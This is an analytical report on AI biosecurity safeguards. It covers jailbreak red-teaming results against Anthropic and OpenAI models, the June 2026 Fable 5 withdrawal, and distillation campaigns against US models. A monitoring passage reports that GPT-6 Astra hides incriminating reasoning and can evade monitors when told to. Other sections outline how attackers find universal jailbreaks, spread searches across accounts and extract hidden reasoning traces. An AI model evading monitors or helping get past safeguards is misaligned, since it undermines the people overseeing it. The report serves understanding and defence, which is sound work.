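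In biology, when OpenAI has only weak evidence against a user, such as a 1 in 18 chance that the account is dangerous, it can make Astra refuse more of that user's requests instead of banning the account. An honest scientist would lose some help but keep the account. OpenAI has published no set of biology cases like Anthropic's, so it is hard to tell how often it restricts or bans accounts or how often it is wrong.

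OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's work with tools, such as browsing or running code, in its products. This monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, such as going beyond what the user authorised, rather than attempts by users to make a weapon. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to better behaviour. But it also found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to, so some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour that is harder to see.

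### How much privacy should customers give up?

Retaining data has a downside for customers even if no one at the AI company reads it. A biotechnology firm's prompts may contain unpublished sequences worth more than its laboratory equipment, and Anthropic also does drug research. Anthropic promises to use the stored data only for safety, and the access log would help an auditor check that promise, but the firm still has to trust Anthropic and its security.

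The argument for developers retaining data is strongest when they know little about who is using the model, as with resellers and new accounts. It is weaker for a hospital or bank that has its own trained reviewers and a strong interest in catching intruders. Letting such customers hold their own data gives up little protection against outsiders, who are probably a greater danger to them than insiders are.

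A customer that discovers a dangerous biology project may prefer to deal with it quietly, so biology needs an extra condition. Anthropic could add a rule to EFS that requires customers to report biological and chemical alerts, like the 24-hour rule in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and suspend those who repeatedly leave serious ones unanswered. Anthropic would need to know only that an alert existed and whether anyone had dealt with it, so the conversations could stay with the customer.

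## How well have the safeguards withstood deliberate attack?

In the biology cases that Anthropic has published, people got around the restrictions mainly by hiding behind a reseller or using a weaker model. A more determined attacker would try to defeat the strongest model's safeguards with a jailbreak. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that make a model behave as if it had no safeguards across many requests. An attacker could use a universal jailbreak throughout a whole project, whereas a narrow one may give them only one kind of answer before they have to start again.

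### How testers measure resistance

The cheapest test is a fixed list of attack prompts, which a developer can run on every new model and score as a percentage. The list covers only attacks that someone has already devised, and developers can train a model to resist exactly those. Automated attackers are models that write new attacks and adapt them to the replies, for as long as the developer pays for the computing. If an automated attacker has 50 attempts, OpenAI passes the tested model only if it withstands all 50.

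Companies also use people to test their safeguards. In a bug bounty, a company offers prizes to outsiders who find a flaw. In expert red-teaming, hired specialists or government staff attack the system, often with more information than an ordinary user has. Testers commonly report how many hours they needed to find the first universal jailbreak. Davies (2025) uses this measure in *State of Jailbreaks* for his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, but considers it rough.

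Hours from a bounty are an even rougher measure, because they add up the efforts of people with very different skills. A thousand hours may mean a hundred people who each spent ten hours trying much the same ideas. Even if every hour were equally likely to produce a discovery, 1,000 hours without one would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true rate as high as one every 330 hours or so. Ten people working full time would put in that many hours in about a week.

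### Tests in biology and chemistry

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues, describes Anthropic's first large test. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, the participants were attacking an early prototype, which refused far too many ordinary requests for Anthropic to release it.

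In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public trial of an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. In about a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Within days, four of them had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. This version was much less disruptive for legitimate users than the prototype.

The redesigned classifiers of 2026 have held up so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that about 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The hours alone don't establish the apparent improvement on 2025. If the new system were as weak as the one in the public trial, which had one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would still have had about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The new testers may have been more skilled than the public, which would make their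 failure to find one more impressive. Anthropic also found that successful attacks were rarer than on any design it had tested before, which is better evidence of progress.

Government testers have broken the safeguards of every system they have tried. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The report compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the later one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

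Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and the UK AI Security Institute doesn't name them, so some of the difference may be between companies. Davies reports that new models from different developers took his team between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break. The testers also broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the later system. They probably spent most of the seven hours inventing it, so someone who obtained the finished method could use it much faster. After bypassing the safeguards, the testers got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute cautions that these answers may still be wrong, or of no use to a novice.

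Biology is among the best-defended subjects. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards in biology and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. He credits targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, because greater general ability has done little to make models harder to break. In a public contest, differences in models' scores on a science exam accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack. But over two years of testing, Davies's team has responded to each advance in the defences with more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks developers are a long way from solving the problem.

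The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards were uneven even within a single subject, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. SecureBio's refusal test of GPT-6 Astra suggested the same.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI began its biology bounties in 2025 with ChatGPT agent. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated the offer for the next model. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions, all on biology, and allowed attacks only through the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool.

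In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000. OpenAI did not disclose there whether anyone had won an earlier prize, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI may have raised the prize because nobody had succeeded when it was $25,000, or because too few skilled people had thought that amount worth their time.

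An unclaimed prize would be encouraging but would leave it uncertain whether the safeguards could stop a real attacker. To win the GPT-5.5 prize, a single prompt had to work on all five questions, from a fresh conversation, without triggering moderation. A real attacker can use a different method for each question and may be satisfied with three answers.

### GPT-6 Astra under attack

OpenAI has published more detailed results for the GPT-6 models. It used attacker models to write prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, then measured how often each newer model refused. GPT-6 Sol and Luna are cheaper models released after Astra, later in September 2026.

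| Attack prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |

The comparison favours the new models, because the attackers had optimised the prompts against the old ones. GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse far more than 5.8% of dangerous requests in ordinary use. But memorisation doesn't explain all of the gain, since half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over a conversation. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's resistance may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

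These scores are for the model alone, with no classifiers running. An attacker can keep trying, even when the model refuses 97.3% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. OpenAI relies on its monitors to catch attacks that get past the model, and on account checks to detect the many failed attempts.

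OpenAI also attacked the whole system, including its safeguards. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time, counting only the computing for the model under attack. The attackers had access to Astra's hidden reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, which outsiders don't have. OpenAI found no significant weakening against old jailbreaks. It did find new jailbreaks that got the system to help exploit software flaws, and it added mitigations.

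Four private red-teaming firms then tested the system and were told which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require that it unlock forbidden content and leave the model working well. This is a good result, but OpenAI reports it for biology and cybersecurity together, so readers can't tell how much of the effort went into biology. OpenAI also explains how it measures severity for cybersecurity but not for biology. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

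### Indirect evidence from Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it published results from attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards but none for the new biology safeguards. It also published no biology results in August, when it announced the narrower biology classifier. The cybersecurity tests are therefore the closest available evidence of how well Fable's broad blocking withstands attack.

Outsiders in a cybersecurity bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's partners sent the model single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of the requests.

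The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress. Its testers had a working jailbreak for single questions about attacking software within a few hours, according to Fable's system card, in which Anthropic reproduces the institute's findings. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks, where the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a whole task, and they were still testing when Anthropic published the card. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether the classifiers did so depends on whether the answers to single questions count as a break.

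The total hours spent attacking a safeguard are also a poor measure of how well it holds up. A small team of specialists got further in an afternoon than the bounty hunters did in 1,000 hours, although the two groups may have had different targets and rules.

It is hard to say whether Fable's biology safeguards are stronger or weaker than this. They follow the same general design but have their own rules and training data. At launch they blocked almost everything to do with biology, so an attacker had to conceal the subject of a question as well as its purpose. The August update removed some of that protection. The institute's jailbreak was least reliable on long tasks that the model had to carry out on its own, which cyberattacks often require. A trained biologist might need only written answers to separate questions, which is the kind of help the testers obtained within hours.

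### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The same week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), but the matter escalated when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House on a call scheduled for other reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

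Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic got 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. By the evening of Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department had issued an export-control directive barring Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, even inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

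Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic's own tests supported her view. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

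Anthropic changed the safeguards anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government approved some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change.

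A reported flaw in one field left every customer without the model for almost three weeks, including those who used it for accounting or translation. If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, because weaker models on the market offered the same help. The public evidence suggests the response was out of proportion, though the government may have known something it didn't publish.

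A penalty this large gives developers a strong reason to fix flaws quickly. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a team that monitors key channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. But the penalty also encourages developers to block too much, since one publicised bypass can now hurt a company more than thousands of needless refusals. It could discourage reporting too, because a researcher who finds a small flaw may hesitate to tell the company if doing so could take the product off the market. The company, meanwhile, has more reason to insist that a flaw is not a jailbreak.

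Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. To settle such disputes, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it.

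Under the draft, a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other qualities. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably get a 0. That would be convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the rule, but the rule is sensible. The scoring would need adjusting for biology, because the draft adds the four scores together and a narrow, obscure method can therefore rate fairly low even if it helps an expert a great deal. The draft lets reviewers raise the rating if a single output is severe enough, and in biology they might have to do so routinely.

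### Is it enough to make attacks slow and costly?

Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI likewise wants attackers to need considerable time and effort. This approach works well against attackers who need many successes.

Suppose a fraudster uses a jailbreak to write scam messages, each worth $5 to him, and each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading the developer to find and fix the jailbreak. He can expect to send about 1,000 messages and make $5,000, so the scheme would lose money if the jailbreak cost more than that to find. The UK institute measured seven hours of expert effort, which comes to $1,400 at $200 an hour. That wouldn't deter him, but four times as much would. Better detection would also deter him, because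 if the chance were 1 in 100, he would make only about $500, less than the $1,400 he spent.

A person building a weapon isn't looking for a profit and doesn't need the jailbreak to keep working. The next table gives the chance of obtaining every answer before the developer detects any of them, if each answer carries the same independent risk of detection.

| Risk of detection per answer | 5 answers needed | 20 answers needed | 1,000 answers needed |
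|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | Practically zero |

A 1% risk of detection per answer would stop the fraudster, but someone who needs 20 answers would still succeed about four times out of five. To stop that person reliably, the developer has to detect a large share of individual answers, which is nearly the same as blocking them.

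The number of answers an attacker needs depends on their expertise. If novices need repeated troubleshooting, as OpenAI expects, a developer would have many chances to notice them. An expert might need help with only a few difficult steps and would know how to ask about them. Making attacks harder therefore protects least against experts working on novel weapons, who could also do the most damage.

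The calculation leaves out the search for a jailbreak, when an attacker is most likely to be detected. Anthropic's red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the 2026 classifiers to find one high-risk vulnerability. An outsider who made even 1% as many would probably set off many flags and could lose the account long before finding anything. Professional testers presumably don't have to worry about bans, and OpenAI's testers even learned which layer had stopped them. A lone attacker would therefore probably need more hours than were reported in these tests. But a well-funded group can spread the search over many accounts, and anyone who gets a working jailbreak from someone else can skip the search.

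Late detection is also more useful in biology than it appears from the table. A scam message does its damage when the victim reads it, but a weapon would take weeks or months of laboratory work after the last answer arrived. If the developer knew who had received the answers, the authorities might have time to intervene. But the developer often won't know, and a ban alone may achieve little, as in the chikungunya case.

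The UK AI Security Institute makes a more modest case for imperfect safeguards. The cost of building a model with any given ability has tended to fall quickly, so the institute thinks it will be very difficult to ensure that every capable system has good defences. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can still delay the time when dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". On this view, safeguards that hold back most people for long enough are useful even if a few skilled attackers get through. The delay helps only if governments and companies use it, for example to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

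## What is known about companies copying frontier models through distillation?

Safeguards on the strongest models delay attackers longer when other developers take longer to offer the same abilities. Distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers, may shorten that delay. The company doesn't need a jailbreak, because its model can learn a great deal from replies to ordinary questions that no biology classifier would block.

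### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries, and then selects one. In the classic form of distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. Training adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

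L = − Σₜ Σᵥ P(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log Q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far, and v runs over the vocabulary. P is the teacher's probability for a token and Q is the student's. The loss is smallest when Q equals P everywhere. For example, the prompt might be "The capital of Australia is", with the teacher giving 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and 4% to everything else. The student then learns the right answer, how much probability the teacher gives it, and which wrong answer the teacher gives the most probability.

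Developers can do this with their own models or with open-weight ones. A hosted model usually returns only text, so an outsider has to fine-tune the student on the text with a simpler loss:

L = − Σₜ log Q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

From one reply, the student sees "Canberra" and learns nothing about "Sydney". But if the outsider sent the same prompt a thousand times, about 900 replies would be "Canberra" and about 60 would be "Sydney", and the average of the second loss would be close to the first. The text carries the same information with more noise, which a company can make up for by collecting more text.

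An outsider can also use the teacher to score the student's attempts in reinforcement learning. The student attempts a task many times, and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. The student thus learns from the teacher's judgement without imitating its writing.

Both losses add up over tokens, which helps explain why a reasoning trace is more useful for training than a plain answer. If the answer to an algebra problem is 7, a student trained on "7" gets one token of guidance and may memorise it. A 2,000-token trace also includes the method, the false starts and the final check. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

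Records of agents at work are valuable for similar reasons. When a model fixes a software bug, the record shows which files it opened, which commands it ran, their output, and what it did when a test failed. The public web has plenty of finished programs but far fewer such records. Without copying them from another model, a company would have to pay skilled people to produce them or have its own weaker model find solutions by trial and error.

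Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distill their large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, and the licences of many open-weight models allow outsiders to train on their outputs. OpenAI's terms restrict using outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. The technique is the same in every case, so the dispute is about whether a company had permission and how it got access.

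### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts.

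| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four-fifths | Agentic coding, use and coordination of tools |

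DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces text that can be used for training even if the provider hides the model's original reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used these to train its own models to avoid such subjects. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic discovered its campaign. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

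Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's product plans. In some cases other firms had seen the same people on their platforms. This is fairly specific evidence that the companies collected the data, but Anthropic published only a summary of it, not the logs. Even the logs wouldn't show which answers were used in training or how much they improved the resulting model.

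The 24,000 accounts sent 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be about seven a day per account, fewer than many programmers send in a morning. A usage limit strict enough to stop such an account would also stop many paying customers.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so if there were fewer than 1,000, each made more than 3,400 exchanges on average, about five times the overall average. Some accounts may have served several purposes, since one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with its other customers' requests. A reviewer looking at one of these accounts might see a data-analysis prompt alongside requests for help with a cover letter or homework. Anthropic could recognise the campaigns only by comparing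 accounts, which revealed nearly identical prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

Collecting the data was also cheap compared with developing a frontier model. If the average reply were 5,000 tokens long (an invented figure), the three campaigns would have collected 80 billion tokens. Those tokens would have cost $1.2 million at $15 per million, the 2025 list price for output from Claude's mid-sized Sonnet models.

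A small distillation campaign can still be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers had another OpenAI model translate the answers and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but about 30 times the number of answers selected for this project.

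Anthropic did not list biology or chemistry among the targets, although it mentioned biological weapons when it warned about copies without safeguards. A student model that learns to reason better about software may also reason better about experiments, but Anthropic's disclosure is not evidence that anyone tried to extract weapons knowledge.

### Further accusations

The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported came later. In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate banking committee, it accused people linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, identifies the group as Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. The accounts together averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but each averaged only about 26, which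 would be unremarkable for an office worker with a coding assistant.

OpenAI complained before Anthropic did. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that on 12 February OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models and of disguising its access. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI's disclosure corroborates Anthropic's account. It does to some extent, because the two companies see different traffic, but both want the US government to act against the same competitors.

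Google has described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. One instruction was for the model to keep its thinking in the user's language, and Google inferred from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning traces.

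The latest of these disclosures, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes an operation that began in the first week of July 2026. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models so that the models reproduced reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden. They did this without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this link.

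These accounts all come from companies that sell the models. The Reuters investigation is more independent because it relies on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Alibaba researchers explained in April 2025 that they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in other languages, which they refined, scored and then used to train some of the smaller models in the Qwen family. A team from the food-delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in February 2026 that it had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, to help train a small model to write such plans. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models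 to train defence systems* (2026).

The documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, and that some publish their methods. They are weaker evidence for the covert campaigns, since publishing a paper about a few thousand answers from GPT-4o is very different from using 25,000 fake accounts.

### The advisory by three US agencies

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They recommended countermeasures, including giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers.

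In the advisory, the agencies allege that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also allege that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. But the agencies published no logs, documents or technical comparisons of the models, so outsiders have to judge the claims mainly by whether they fit known facts.

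The section on DeepSeek fails that test. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| Model listed as a source for R1 and V3 | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
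| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

At most three of the twelve were available when R1 came out: GPT-4, GPT-4o and an entry called "GPT-4 Mini", which may mean GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies describe.

DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 throughout that year, including V3.2 in December. A plausible innocent explanation is that the agencies grouped all of these under the original names and gave the wrong end date. If so, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list, but most of them couldn't have contributed to the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous and persuaded many people that export controls were failing. The advisory gives very little support for the idea that distillation produced that breakthrough. The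 error doesn't affect Anthropic's separate evidence against DeepSeek.

The list for Moonshot also has odd entries. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs is hard to call theft. It also includes GPT-3, from 2020, whose outputs were of little use for training by mid-2025, when the agencies say the campaign began.

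### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

The agencies claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made the same accusation on 22 July. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching US models. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not answer a request for comment before the article appeared.

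Moonshot had little time to train K3 on Fable's outputs. Fable was available for only about three days in June before its withdrawal, and it returned on 1 July. K3 was already public when Kratsios made his accusation, so Moonshot had at most three more weeks with Fable. Nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as K3 has, from scratch in three weeks, so Fable could have influenced only the last stages of training. That could still matter, because developers teach a model much of its skill at coding and using tools in those stages, and a few weeks is enough to collect a great many examples. Moonshot may well have used Fable data to train K3, but K3 is almost certainly not a copy of Fable.

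Moonshot has published a comparison of K3 with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and concedes that K3 still trails both. If Moonshot ran the Fable tests itself, some of its traffic to Fable was for evaluation. Evaluation might be hard to tell apart from distillation in server logs, because both involve sending large batches of difficult questions.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' work, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because a company can put a lot of effort into something that accounts for only part of its success.

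The volume of distilled data also doesn't show how much it contributed to a model. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But most of that total was ordinary text, from which a model learns language and general knowledge, and a small set of excellent examples later in training can have a much larger effect per token. Measuring the contribution would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the companies themselves could do.

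The agencies also call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent, but DeepSeek disclosed in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Much of the confusion came from people who quoted the number without that caveat.

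People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers had reason to praise the method, but they warned in their paper that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

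*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, a US think tank on technology competition, compares the best US and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between them fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

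The gap therefore narrowed fastest before most of the campaigns for which the agencies give dates, and it widened in 2025, when several of them were under way. If distillation were the main cause of the narrowing, one would expect the opposite. But earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP, which favours stronger action against distillation, accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of copying. It also cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts.

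The best evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.AI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI had been relying on the outputs of American models to build its flagship. Yet in the same week it released GLM-5.4, which extends an older model of 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says design changes let GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. The company did not immediately respond to questions about the delay.

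### China's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July, it had said that many US companies distilled Chinese models.

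The ministry is right that distillation is legitimate and useful, and the agencies say so too. But the accusation is about fake accounts and evaded restrictions, which the ministry's point doesn't address. An American start-up that trains on outputs from an openly licensed Qwen model has permission. The ministry's comparison would hold only if US firms had disguised themselves to get something a Chinese company had refused to sell them.

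Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of the collection could be intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against real theft, though it made no specific promises.

The charge of a double standard is stronger when applied to how American companies got their own training data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes a sceptical reaction to the February disclosure. Months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Reddit had separately sued the company over scraping. Other lawsuits accuse OpenAI and its competitors of training on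 writers' and artists' work without consent or payment.

A company that claims the right to train on everyone else's published text is in an awkward position when it calls a competitor a thief for training on its model's text. This weakens its claim to sympathy, and perhaps to compensation. It doesn't weaken the safety argument, because whether a distilled model has safeguards doesn't depend on whether Anthropic paid the writers whose text it trained on. The safety and competition arguments also support different remedies, because good safeguards in a distilled model should greatly reduce the safety objection but would not reduce the competitive one.

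### What the law says

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, Reuters reported in November 2026. A developer can close a rival's accounts and sue for breach of contract, but a contract is hard to enforce against a Chinese company that signed up through a reseller under a false name. Copyright is little help because US law protects only works with a human author, and a model's answers generally have none. According to a White House memo on foreign distillation, existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are inadequate for large-scale extraction. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios alleged that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

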